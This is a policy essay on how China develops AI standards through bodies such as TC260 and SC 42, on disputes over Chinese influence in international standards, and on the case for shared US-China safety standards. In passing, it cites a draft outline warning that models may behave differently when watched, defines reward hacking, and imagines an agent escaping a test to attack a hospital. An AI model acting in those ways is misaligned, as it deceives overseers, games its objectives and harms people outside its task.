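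Standards are not always faster than regulation, however. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate people, such as companion chatbots. TC260 planned a mandatory standard to supply the technical detail. The CAC and its partners finished the rules in April 2026, but the drafters of the standard then had to revise their text to match and did not expect approval until April 2027, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026).

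### The agencies and their committees

SAC, which approves national standards, is part of the SAMR, and its head, Deng Zhiyong, is also a deputy head of the SAMR. Xinhua's *China's issuance of national standards up 56 pct in 2025* (2026) reports that China issued 4,929 national standards in 2025, 56 per cent more than in 2024. AI is therefore a small part of the agencies' work.

Two of SAC's technical committees handle most of its AI work. The general one, SAC/TC28/SC42, mirrors the international SC 42. It covers terminology, testing, chips, data, management and trustworthiness. By July 2025 it had 27 working groups and 602 member companies, and 106 of its experts were registered with the international committee. Ten of the 12 groups it added in 2024 deal with particular industries.

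The mirror committee also gives China a way to take part in drafting international standards. By December 2025, Chinese experts were convening two of SC 42's working groups, on data and on computational approaches, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). An American had convened the data group a year earlier.

The other committee is TC260, which writes the main standards for AI safety and security under the CAC's guidance. The CAC takes a visible part in TC260's meetings, and the agenda for the March 2026 plenary session lists the CAC's deputy director, Wang Jingtao (SESEC, 2026).

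The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is involved in both committees through the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which it oversees and which provides the secretariat for each. The CAC therefore guides a committee that an MIIT institute runs day to day. The MIIT also organises sector standards, which apply to one industry and rank below national standards.

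A separate coordinating body, the National Artificial Intelligence Standardization General Group, dates from 2018 (SESEC's *SAC/TC28/SC42 AI Standards Week in 2025* (2025)). It maintains the overall plan and decides which organisations will be responsible for which national standards.

### From first draft to national standard

GB/T 45654, which sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services, shows how this system develops a standard. TC260 first released a draft technical document for comment in October 2023 (TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023)) and issued the final version in February 2024 (TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024)). Developers could start following that version while the committee prepared the formal standard.

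In May 2024 TC260 published a draft national standard for comment. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and SAC issued the final version on 25 April 2025, TC260 posted it online on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 November. These dates come from the translation of SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The process took 18 months from the first draft to the standard taking effect, while ISO and IEC needed about three years for their standard on AI impact assessment.

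The preface names 41 drafting organisations. Roughly sorted, they are 23 companies, 12 universities or research laboratories, and six state bodies. The companies include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, which would themselves have to meet the requirements. CESI is listed first, followed by the national centre for responding to network emergencies. The list also includes the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which belongs to the police.

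For less settled technology, the SAMR and SAC may first publish a guiding technical document, with the prefix GB/Z, which companies try out before anyone decides whether to turn it into a recommended or mandatory standard. One notice of 30 April 2026 approved 16 such documents, the first on grading the intelligence of AI devices (国家市场监督管理总局's *关于批准发布《人工智能终端智能化分级 第1部分：参考框架》等16项国家标准化指导性技术文件的公告* (2026)).

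Chinese officials speak of turning industrial practice into standards, and a series on how AI agents connect with one another was developed this way. CESI and more than 80 organisations launched a joint initiative on agent protocols at the 2025 World AI Conference. By December companies were testing the protocols in pilots, and in 2026 the SAMR and SAC approved eight guiding documents. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (马, 2026) reports that CESI led the drafting with Huawei, Tsinghua University and about 30 others. One participant, the business software maker Inspur, said it had turned its own experience of designing and securing agents into clauses of the text, which shows why companies want to be among the drafters.

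### How much the state directs

Zhu calls China's standards system "state-guided but enterprise-led", though foreign critics often assume that ministries dictate standards and companies obey. Zhu traces the companies' leading role partly to the 2017 revision of the Standardization Law, which encourages companies and research institutes to take part. CESI depends on them for expertise, and in Zhu's view the government has practically outsourced the drafting.

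In Zhu's account, the state's role changes as standards develop. It starts as a catalyst, using published plans to tell companies which standards it wants. It then supports the drafting by setting up committees and giving selected companies access to resources. Later it supervises, limits what companies may do, and adopts and publishes the national standards.

Companies also set standards without going through a committee. From 2017 to 2022 the government chose 23 companies as a "national AI team" to run open platforms for smaller businesses. It gave Baidu space to test self-driving cars, Tencent public medical data and Alibaba data on city infrastructure. A small company that builds on Tencent's medical imaging tools will tend to adopt Tencent's formats and methods, and may come to depend on them. Zhu argues that this makes the leading companies' choices standard in practice. The state has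 used competition law to keep these companies in check, and revised it in 2022 to cover abuses that rely on technology.

Evidence from committee meetings supports part of Zhu's finding. In July 2025 experts argued over the names, definitions and scope of several drafts, and their comments on three documents about industrial AI models required major changes. Ministries do not seem to have settled those questions in advance.

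The state plays a larger role in safety standards. Zhu notes that TC260's 2024 document took its main risk categories directly from rules issued by seven government departments, and that the first category is violating "core socialist values." Six state bodies also helped draft GB/T 45654, which is hard to reconcile with Zhu's earlier finding that research institutes and private companies had drafted all the national AI standards.

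The mandatory standard for AI agents is a clearer test because it was contested. When TC260 discussed the CAC's proposal in spring 2026, some participants objected that the definition of an agent was unclear, the technology was immature, and binding rules might hold back innovation. SAC ordered the standard anyway in June, with the state-owned China Mobile leading the drafting. Companies can therefore influence the details, but the state decided that there would be a binding standard.

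Chinese officials could reply that the European Union does something similar when it passes a law and asks standards bodies to supply the technical detail. That is a fair defence of state guidance in general, but it doesn't answer the objection to political content.

### The 2024 plan and the number of standards

The main plan is MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which the ministry issued with the CAC, SAC and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. The guidelines' targets for 2026 are more than 50 new national and industry standards, more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards, and participation in at least 20 international standards.

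The plan has seven parts:

- common foundations, such as terminology and testing
- supporting technology, such as data and chips
- key technologies, such as large models and agents
- products and services
- manufacturing
- applications in other sectors, such as health and education
- safety and governance

Safety is thus one part of a programme whose stated purpose is mainly industrial growth. The safety part still covers a lot, including data, algorithms, testing, the labelling of AI content, ethics reviews, fairness and whether people can trace and explain a system's results.

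According to SESEC, the mirror committee and the General Group had identified 280 standards for the planned system by July 2025. By December the total was 344, of which 136 were national standards and 208 were sector standards. These totals include unfinished projects, so they are a poor measure of the rules companies face.

More recent counts cover finished standards. SAC said in June 2026 that China had published more than 40 national AI standards since the start of 2025 (第一财经's *2025年至今我国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准* (2026)). In August a vice-minister at the MIIT gave a total of nearly 200 "key standards", according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The second figure probably includes sector standards. For comparison, the international committee SC 42 published 40 documents in its first seven years, but unlike SAC it needs the support of dozens of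 countries.

A high count of standards can also reflect how planners divide up the work. The series on grading the intelligence of AI devices, for example, has nine parts, including separate ones for televisions, glasses, speakers and earphones. The count doesn't show whether companies follow the standards or whether the standards make products safer.

### TC260's AI safety working group

Until 2026 TC260 had no working group devoted to AI safety. It invited organisations to join one on 20 March (Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026)) and formally established it at a meeting in Zhuhai that began on 31 March. The group, WG9, is to survey existing AI safety standards, propose an overall system and write new texts. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs the group, which began with 89 member organisations.

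At its first meeting, WG9 discussed eight new proposals, five standards already under development and two projects to translate standards into foreign languages. It met again in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, when more than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations considered 16 proposed national standards, according to *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (Trivium Tech, 2026). After a third meeting on 18 July, *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (每日新闻摘录, 2026) reported that safety standards for six fields of application would soon go out for public comment.

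Three full meetings in under four months is fast compared with international standard-setting, where a single ballot on a draft lasts 12 weeks. This pace somewhat supports the claim that China's system can respond quickly to new risks, but it also leaves members little time to test a requirement before taking a position on it.

### Several bodies working on the same thing

The agencies' work on agents also overlaps. The mirror committee prepared the documents on how agents connect, while WG9 is handling the CAC's mandatory standard on agent applications. TC260's data security group is considering a separate standard on how agents process data. In March 2026 the MIIT sought comments on 121 proposed sector standards, including one on the safe use of the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools (每日经济新闻's *全国网络安全标准化技术委员会发布《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》* (2026)).

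Critics attribute this sort of overlap to rivalry between ministries, since the ministry that writes a standard gains influence over the industry. A company that makes agents may have to satisfy several documents with different definitions and tests. The overlap is clear from the public record, but it could also reflect a division of labour, with one body working on compatibility and another on security.

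Defenders of the system can point to the General Group's coordinating role and to CESI, whose staff support both committees and can spot contradictions early. In a joint policy on agents issued in May 2026, the CAC, the MIIT and the state planning agency also called for companies to use the agent connection standards. Such coordination should reduce conflicts, although it didn't prevent four separate projects on closely related subjects.

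### Texts that appear late

Outsiders can only assess or adopt a standard if they can read it. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, found that China had taken "a step backward in transparency" by often holding back the full text of new generative AI standards for months. GB/T 45654 became public 66 days after it was issued. Two companion standards, on training data and data labelling, were final in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy of either by 19 December.

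One reply is that TC260 publishes drafts and invites comments, so their main ideas are public. In August 2026 it gave the public 60 days to comment on seven draft standards, and USITO (2026), which represents American technology companies in China, passed the request on to them. But the comment period varies a good deal. TC260 set a deadline only nine days after publishing its draft guidelines on AI ethics (*TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026)), which could leave a foreign company little time to respond after translating them.

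Drafts are also an unreliable guide to the final text. CSET's translators found much more detail in the final GB/T 45654 than in the earlier draft, including on personal data and copyright. Companies had the final version four months before it took effect, which partly answers the complaint. But the delays are awkward for officials who describe Chinese standards as public goods, because other countries cannot use a standard until they can obtain its text.

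### Foreign companies and international texts

WG9's founding members include the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm, which SESEC sees as a sign of growing international engagement. Members can follow the work and comment on it, but foreign companies rarely help draft the standards. Siemens was the only foreign company to help write the first two parts of China's national standard on large models, and no foreign company is listed as a drafter of GB/T 45654. Zhu's examples of foreign participation are Microsoft and IBM, which contributed to a 2021 white paper.

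Chinese officials can answer that they already adopt plenty of foreign practice. The SAMR put the rate at which China converts international standards into domestic ones at 88.9 per cent (China Daily's *Conversion rate of intl standards hits 88.9%* (2026)). But that figure covers every field, and AI seems to be well behind. In July 2025 the mirror committee's international group reported adopting two key standards from SC 42, one on terminology and one on management systems.

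Chinese drafters often borrow from an international text without adopting it. For a standard on assessing how well organisations manage AI risk, they took the process description from ISO/IEC 23894 and added their own grading system. They plan to go further with generative AI. China leads an SC 42 project to write international guidance on the risks of generative AI, and some of the project's experts, from Alibaba Cloud, have proposed a national standard on the same subject.

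When the mirror committee discussed that proposal in December 2025, an Alibaba Cloud expert said that the national standard would use the international framework, but that most of the technical specifications would need to change to suit China. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national standard before the international version was ready, to gain an early advantage. If Chinese experts expect to change a text whose international drafting they lead, other governments have good reason to adapt Chinese standards to their own needs.

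## The case that the contest is overstated

Officials in Washington and Beijing disagree about who should write AI standards, but many on both sides assume that writing them brings power over other countries. *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that this assumption is mostly wrong. Sheehan and Feldgoise don't think China is taking over standards bodies, and they say attempts at manipulation are rare and seldom work. They accept that Chinese participation in these bodies is growing, and they don't consider the Chinese Communist Party trustworthy.

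### Getting a standard passed, then getting it used

A country that wanted to impose a bad standard would first have to get it through a committee. ISO and IEC's voting rules make that hard without broad support, and every new participant dilutes the influence of the others. Even an approved standard might not be used, because most international standards are voluntary. If a Chinese company won approval for a design that suited only itself, its competitors could build something else. Committees that can't agree sometimes publish several standards and let buyers choose, as ISO's committee on shipping containers did.

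Companies with the best technology keep much of their influence whatever happens in standards meetings, because customers may use a method that works even if no committee has approved it. In *Small yards, big tents* (2024), Kerry of the Brookings Institution also describes market adoption as the main test of a standard's quality.

The proposals also matter less than their number suggests. Sheehan and Feldgoise, like Encode, blame Chinese subsidies for a large number of poor ones. Committees often reject these quickly, but reading them still takes everyone's time.

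The market argument and the WiFi example are weaker for safety standards, because an AI developer may pass over a good standard for a lax one that costs less to follow. Regulators can also make a standard binding, and then companies can't simply ignore it. Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge that China and the European Union sometimes write standards into regulation, but treat this as the exception.

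The voting rules are also less of a safeguard early in a project. Sheehan and Feldgoise point out that the people who write the first drafts often have an outsized effect on the result, and that the Chinese government gives its companies money and technical staff to write good drafts, which need not break any rule. Other countries can strike out a sentence they dislike, but they may not notice that the draft leaves out a risk.

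### What participants report

In 2021 NIST asked American organisations about Chinese influence on international standards. Sheehan and Feldgoise examined 15 replies from private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations. Only one described a case of undue influence, and two others said the problem existed. American standards professionals also told Sheehan and Feldgoise in private that Chinese participants usually follow the rules, and that some of their proposals are good and some are weak.

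Fifteen replies are weak evidence, and a company that sells to China has a reason not to complain publicly. Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge this and add that some respondents may have feared an overreaction from Washington. They call their conclusion tentative and want a much wider survey.

Barrett (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition*, a report for the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney. Barrett found no sign yet that any country had captured ISO or IEC, though this could change. This finding rests partly on a study that NIST commissioned at the direction of Congress, in which American companies judged the two organisations' safeguards robust. That study seems to come from the same consultation that Sheehan and Feldgoise used, so the two reports aren't fully independent evidence.

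Both reports treat the ITU's standards arm, ITU-T, as an exception. Barrett cites research showing that Chinese companies' share of annual contributions to telecoms standards there rose from 4 per cent in 2002 to 55 per cent in 2021. Participants complain that weak procedures let geopolitics drive decisions. Sheehan and Feldgoise report that many companies have responded by leaving ITU-T or ignoring its standards, which limits the damage but leaves fewer people to object.

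The sceptics also doubt that China locks other countries into its standards through the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of overseas infrastructure projects. Sheehan and Feldgoise found few documented cases beyond some railways, where package deals often require Chinese standards and the buyer may then need Chinese companies for maintenance. Chinese standards experts told them that the many agreements on mutual recognition of standards had "no substance". But Wong and Fedasiuk worry more about Chinese practices spreading through cheap AI models, a concern that evidence about committees and railways doesn't address.

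### How a contest could damage the bodies themselves

Sheehan and Feldgoise think the United States could do more harm to the international standards system than China. If Washington cut public funding for standards work or tried to ban Chinese participants, other countries might stop treating the resulting standards as international. American and European standards experts told them that excluding China would probably destroy the system. American companies have benefited from that system, and without it they would face more national standards and more duplicate products.

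American companies faced a milder version of this problem until the Commerce Department clarified its export controls in 2024. A company that skipped standards meetings to avoid violating the controls left its competitors to write the standards.

Kerry worries that government involvement could undermine the research-driven, bottom-up character of standards work. Barrett observes that the United States, the European Union and Australia all now say that standards should reflect their values, a marked change from their earlier hands-off approach. If American delegates are instructed to secure American dominance, they will find it harder to object when Chinese delegates have instructions too.

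Both reports recommend action. Sheehan and Feldgoise want the US government to monitor abuses, pay travel and salary costs for small companies and civil society groups, and speed up visas so that more meetings can take place in the United States. Advocates of American leadership want much of the same. The main disagreement is over whether officials should direct the work or help more people take part in it.

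### What counts of posts measure

People on both sides use counts of committee posts to show who has influence, but the result depends on which posts they count. Sheehan and Feldgoise counted only secretariats and found that China held 69 at ISO in 2021, slightly fewer than in 2016, and ranked sixth. Barrett also counted the convenors of working groups and found that China had 373 posts in 2023, up from 21 in 1998, and ranked third.

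Most of China's posts are in working groups. A working group's convenor may affect a standard's text more than a secretariat that organises ballots does, so Barrett's count is probably the better guide to influence over wording. That count also makes China's rise look more important than Sheehan and Feldgoise's count does.

China has also become the most active participant in ISO, as a participating member of 763 committees and subcommittees in 2024, up from 668 in 2021 and 465 in 2005. But Barrett warns that a small, well-prepared delegation can achieve more than a large, disorganised one, and the membership figures don't measure how many people a country sends.

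| Measure | Date | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO secretariats | 2021 | 69 (sixth) | Second | Sheehan and Feldgoise |
| ISO secretariats and convenors | 2023 | 373 (third) | Ahead of China | Barrett |
| IEC secretariats | 2024 | 15 | 27 | Barrett |
| SC 42 officers | November 2024 | 1 of 17 | 3 of 17 | ISO/IEC JTC 1 |
| SC 42 editors reappointed | October 2019 | 1 of 13 projects | 2 of 13 projects | ISO/IEC JTC 1 |
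| SC 42 editors reappointed | October 2020 | 1 of 11 projects | None | ISO/IEC JTC 1 |

Barrett argues that China's rise mostly reflects its economic growth. China still has fewer leadership posts than its numbers of patents and scientific papers would predict, while European countries have more than theirs would predict. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden takeover, though Chinese subsidies may inflate the patent figures. The comparison can't show whether the people in those posts act fairly.

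Barrett's figures also show a larger imbalance that has little to do with the rivalry. In 2023, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, held 84 per cent of ISO's leadership posts, China held about 11.5 per cent, and all other countries held the remaining 4.5 per cent. India produced the third-largest number of scientific and engineering papers in 2022, yet in 2024 it held only 24 leadership posts at ISO and none at IEC. Chinese officials have a point when they complain that developing countries are missing, although China's rise has not given those countries many more posts.

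National totals also don't show the influence of companies. Barrett gives the example of an American company whose experts in Los Angeles, London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney could each take part for a different country. A Chinese multinational could do the same.

### What it means to have led 78 standards

SAMR, China's market regulator, says China has led 78 international AI standards. Xinhua reported that SAMR classed 29 of them as foundational, covering areas such as data governance, human-computer interaction, security and trustworthiness. The other 49 were for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing, and involved 15 technical standards bodies that SAMR coordinated.

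"Led" could mean that a Chinese organisation proposed the project, supplied its leader or editor, or convened the group that wrote it. The project might be a published standard or an early draft. Each of these involves some influence, but proposing a text does not guarantee that the proposer's wording will be published. In Xinhua's account, SAMR did not say which meaning it used or which international bodies it counted.

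SAMR's 29 foundational standards probably include some from outside SC 42. If they all came from that committee, they would equal more than a quarter of the 101 published documents and active projects it had in September 2025, which would be a remarkable share. Smart cities are one of the fields SAMR named, and according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*, a Chinese expert convenes the smart cities working group of JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee.

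SAMR's figures for standards on all subjects suggest that its claims are plausible but less dramatic than they sound. The Star's *China’s international standards conversion at 88.9%* (2026) reported that China led 285 international standards released in 2025 and proposed 505 more. ISO and IEC together published 1,882 standards in 2023, so 285 would be about 15 per cent of a typical year's output. That isn't far above China's share of ISO's leadership posts, and SAMR may also have counted other organisations' standards.

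China's 2024 plan called only for it to have "participated in" at least 20 international standards (SESEC, 2026). The figure of 78 standards led by China probably covers different organisations and industries. If the two figures were comparable, China would have nearly quadrupled its target, and on the stricter measure of leading standards rather than participating in them.

It is also unclear how many of the 78 standards are about safety. The 29 foundational standards are spread across several areas, including security and trustworthiness. Some of the 49 sector standards may include safety requirements, but a method for describing factory data would count towards that total just as much as a test to prevent robots from injuring people.

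An equivalent American total would be hard to produce because the US government doesn't run the work. But the United States holds the more senior administrative posts. ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat, and its *ISO/IEC Joint Technical Committee (JTC) 1, Information Technology* confirms that ANSI also runs JTC 1's.

SC 42's records are more useful because they show who edited particular texts. When the committee approved its first three trustworthiness projects in October 2018, it chose Americans to edit the reports on bias and on trustworthiness in general, and a French editor for the report on the robustness of neural networks. A German edited the standard on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894. The Chinese editor on the 2019 and 2020 lists, Wanzhong Ma, edited an overview of computational methods.

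These lists show that people from several countries shaped the committee's early safety work and that China's part in editing it was small. But the lists are old and cover only reappointments, so they can't disprove a claim about 2026. In October 2024 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) supported Ma as editor of another proposed standard, on describing machine learning models. China has since shown more interest in safety. SESEC (2025) reported that China's mirror committee wants leading roles in governance, trustworthiness and data, and hopes to turn more Chinese standards into international ones.

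### Facial recognition at the ITU

The ITU is a harder case for the sceptics because governments control it and Chinese companies are so active in it. In December 2019 the Financial Times, citing leaked documents, reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the Chinese companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and surveillance of cities and vehicles. It added that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy.

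At least some of this work succeeded. Encode lists ITU standards on facial recognition among those that Chinese companies helped shape. The companies could therefore get their ideas through the ITU, but those ideas might not have passed at ISO, where the procedures are stricter.

The effect of the standards is much less certain. Suppose an African city buys Dahua cameras after the ITU approves a standard that Dahua helped write. The city may have chosen them because they were cheap or because a Chinese bank offered a loan. Showing that the standard mattered would require evidence such as a tender or law that cites it, or a competitor that changed its cameras to comply.

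Sheehan and Feldgoise describe another way to use a weak ITU standard, though they don't discuss this case. Because WTO rules favour international standards, China could get its own requirements adopted by the ITU, then impose them at home as international standards. A foreign camera maker would have to meet rules that its Chinese competitors had written. That would be protectionism inside China, a different problem from exporting surveillance.

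An ITU standard could also make surveillance seem more ordinary, even if no one has to follow it. Officials unsure whether to scan faces in a crowd may be reassured that a United Nations agency has a standard for doing so. Rühlig has a similar worry, that people stop questioning a standard once they rely on it. Sceptics reply that companies can ignore bad standards, but that is a weak answer here because the companies selling cameras want the practice to spread.

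### The guideline on generative AI risks

The project on generative AI risks is the better test of how China influences AI safety standards, because its early documents are public. It began in April 2024 with SAC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), a proposal for a new SC 42 document. SAC was the only proposer and suggested Qing An of Alibaba as project leader. It left blank the space for listing countries with a commercial interest in the subject.

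By the time the proposal went to a ballot in October, the proposer had changed. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's ballot form (2024) lists the committee itself as the proposer, its American manager as the contact, and An still as project leader. The project would therefore count as Chinese in a tally by project leader but not in one by proposer.

The project is now numbered ISO/IEC TS 25568. The Serbian standards institute, ISS (2024), also lists an entry with the same title and scope under the number 25471, so a careless count of proposals could include it twice. The project started in February 2025 in SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, according to *Information technology*, its entry at the German standards body DIN.

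The committee draft was due in August 2025, but its ballot didn't open until 8 May 2026 (ISS, 2026). Publication was due in January 2027. The text will be a Technical Specification, not a full International Standard, and it offers guidance without requiring developers to pass a test.

SAMR told reporters in November that China had developed the guideline jointly with several other countries. That is probably true, but it is also routine, because every new SC 42 project needs experts from at least five members. The early forms list no national co-sponsors, and a member can supply an expert without endorsing China's approach.

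SAMR also called the proposal the world's first for an international standard on governing generative AI. Whether it was first depends on what counts as a standard and a standards body. The non-profit World Digital Technology Academy published two finished documents on testing generative AI in 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s Ant, Baidu, Tencent collaborate with US firms OpenAI, Nvidia*. Researchers from Nvidia and other companies wrote one, and employees of the Chinese company Ant wrote the other. ISO and IEC have far more authority than the academy, but companies can follow documents from any of them.

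ISO's draft outline of the guidance, which SC 42's working group circulated in June 2024, has eight objectives:

- human autonomy, including avoiding models that people can't control
- no catastrophic threat from the knowledge a model generates, such as help with biological or chemical weapons
- no large-scale manipulation or incitement
- accurate content
- privacy and copyright
- transparency and accountability
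- fairness
- security against attacks

The outline then suggests where risks may arise over the life of an AI system, from planning to retirement, and who should deal with them. For example, it warns that a model trained on human feedback may learn to behave differently when people are watching. This is one way people could lose control of a system, a danger that the 2025 announcement of CAISI's duties does not mention.

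Much of the outline's language also appears in Western work on AI safety. The draft guidance on generative AI that NIST published in April 2024, two months before the outline, also used "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content" and "dangerous or violent recommendations" as risk categories. Terms such as reward hacking, where a model finds an unintended way to score well, come from English-language research. A project counted as Chinese may therefore have brought American ideas into an international text from the start.

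The outline's section on accuracy deserves more suspicion, because it says generated content should match "mainstream social values and objective laws". Majority opinion is not always accurate, and a government could use this wording to justify censorship. But the section on fairness says content should reflect various preferences in society, which conflicts with that use. The wording is also much vaguer than the "core socialist values" in China's domestic rules, so each country could interpret it to suit itself.

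The most practical parts were still missing. The sections on treating risks and on controls had headings but no text, and there were no tests or pass marks. China had helped choose which dangers to discuss, but the committee had not yet decided what developers should do about them.

### Whose wording survives

A count can show that Chinese experts sit on more committees and run more working groups than before, but not whether they changed the text of a standard, whether the change made AI safer, or whether anyone followed the standard. Barrett notes that outsiders would need public records of votes and proposals to measure influence properly, and recommends that standards bodies publish more of them.

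A researcher could compare the April 2024 proposal for the generative AI guideline with the June outline, the committee draft and the published text. They could easily see whether the phrase about mainstream values survived and who wrote the missing controls. The comments from national bodies would show who asked for each change and why the group accepted or refused it. Without those comments, the researcher might mistake an editor's deletion of an unclear sentence for a political defeat.

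The same comparison should include projects that other countries started. Singapore has proposed a standard for testing generative AI, which SC 42 discussed in April 2026, according to Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*. If the committee rewrites Singapore's draft as heavily as China's, heavy editing is probably its normal practice. If much more of China's wording than of Singapore's survives on disputed points, and the comments show that other countries objected, it will be harder to argue that the contest is overstated.

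Even then, researchers would have to look outside the committee. They could check which regulators cite the final text, which buyers put it in their contracts, and what developers changed to comply. The wider survey of standards professionals that Sheehan and Feldgoise propose would help too, especially if it let people report pressure anonymously.

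## The case for safety standards shared by both countries

AI systems built in each country will affect people in the other, whichever country has more influence over the wording of standards. Some researchers therefore think the two countries should share at least a few safety standards, even while their companies compete.

Supporters of shared standards argue first that accidents and misuse cross borders. An AI agent that escapes from a test in California could attack a hospital's computers in Guangzhou, and a criminal in either country can download an open-weight model made in the other. If only one country's developers follow a safety rule, people there can still be harmed by the other country's models.

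Precautions are also easier to accept if a rival takes them too. Suppose a thorough test before release takes six weeks. A developer that runs it alone loses six weeks to its rival, but if both run it, neither gains on the other. Each might do better still by skipping the test while the other runs it, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A developer in that position will break any promise that nobody can check. However, a developer that fears causing an accident may prefer to test if its rival does too. A shared standard helps much more in this second situation, called an assurance game, because each side mainly needs to know what the other is doing.

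A standard can also record an agreement without a treaty. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, but engineers can agree on a standard in a committee and leave each government to decide how to use it. The drawback is that neither government has promised the other anything.

### Cihon's argument from trust

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, is an early and detailed version of this case. Cihon feared a race to the bottom, in which governments compete to attract AI companies and speed up development without tightening oversight to match. The possible harms ranged from biased systems to threats to human survival.

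Cihon turned to standards partly because the institutions already existed. International standards bodies had spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries, and companies had accepted significant costs to meet environmental standards. Governments, buyers and trade rules could enforce AI standards in the same ways.

Rivals would develop trust in stages, first using a standards committee to agree on something modest, such as a definition or a way of measuring, and then building stricter agreements on it. Cihon cites as precedents nuclear test bans and the protection of the ozone layer, where the Vienna Convention provided a framework for the later Montreal Protocol. These are good evidence that small agreements can lead to larger ones, but they were treaties, so they don't show that a voluntary standard can start the same process.

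Cihon also thought standards could allow partial openness. A laboratory that publishes everything may give away dangerous capabilities, but its rivals have to guess what it is doing if it publishes nothing. If a Chinese developer publicly commits to a standard on who may handle its model weights, American developers learn something about its security without seeing the weights. They learn much less if they cannot tell whether the commitment is real.

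Cihon raises the worry that standards make AI cheaper to deploy, which could attract more investment and intensify the race, but argues that enforceable safety standards and greater trust would have the opposite effect. That may be right, but only if the safety standards arrive along with the commercial ones, which companies have much stronger reasons to write.

Cihon acknowledges that market forces are too weak to make developers adopt standards for basic research and other work that customers never see. A school can ask for a certificate before it buys a chatbot, but it has no say over what the developer does with an unreleased model. Some of the most serious risks arise before release, so on Cihon's account someone other than the customer has to press for the standard.

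### Three groups that could write the standards

Government safety institutes might apply some of that pressure. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues for giving them a larger part in writing standards, because they have technical staff, government backing and contacts with one another. It sets out three models, which could operate at the same time, and rates each on three criteria. Responsiveness is how fast a group can write and revise standards. Legitimacy depends on how many countries and interested groups take part and accept the result. Expertise depends on whether members know enough to write requirements that someone can check.

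| Who takes part | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied states | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for the most capable models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the allies | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents and recovering from them |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

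The allied group would consist of the 11 original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. It scores high on responsiveness because it is small and fairly like-minded, and high on expertise because the institutes do their own research. Its legitimacy is low because its members are mostly rich countries, and China in particular might reject its standards. The group could later submit those standards to SC 42 to turn them into international standards.

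Adding China raises the legitimacy rating only to medium, because the negotiations would probably be private and exclude most developing countries, companies and civil society groups. Still, other countries would probably copy standards that both of the largest AI powers supported. Responsiveness falls to medium partly because China might not want to join a group of mostly American allies, in which case the two countries could negotiate alone. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, the main obstacle is American suspicion of China's motives in standards work.

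SC 42 has the widest membership but works slowly, and standards bodies typically revise their texts only every five years. It is rated low for expertise because its members are general standards organisations, which rely on outside specialists and may therefore come to depend on industry. The institutes could advise these organisations instead.

Some of these ratings are debatable. "Low" is harsh for a committee with more than 800 experts, even if few of them work on the most capable models. The example of interpretability is also odd, since NIST's 2024 plan listed such techniques among the topics that needed more basic research. The most important choice is to leave safety thresholds to the allies, on the grounds that they have similar values and a similar appetite for risk. The allies would probably agree sooner, but the United States and China would then have no common limit on the models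 that worry people most.

The second model has also weakened on the American side since the US institute became CAISI, which has few staff. China had no formal safety institute in 2024, so the nearest counterparts were the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the main American spokesman in this year's talks.

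### What each side would have to disclose

"Shared standards" could mean anything from a glossary to a system in which each country trusts the other's laboratories. A glossary would take almost no effort, but the two governments don't trust each other enough for such a system.

Vocabulary is the easiest place to start because neither side has to reveal anything about its models. China has already adopted SC 42's terminology standard. Terms that would trigger a duty, such as "serious incident" or "loss of control", are harder to agree on. Either side could press for a definition that excludes its own likely failures, or one that covers more than safety. If an "incident" included a chatbot criticising a government, Beijing could use a safety channel to complain about political speech.

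Incident reporting requires each side to admit that something has gone wrong. A useful warning would identify the kind of system, the time of the incident, the countries affected and whether the developer had contained the problem. Even these details could expose a weakness before anyone had fixed it, or reveal what an unreleased model can do. A government could also abuse the reporting system by reporting trivial incidents and hiding serious ones. A standard form would reduce the risk of revealing too much by specifying what a warning must contain and what it may leave out, but it can't force either government to send one.

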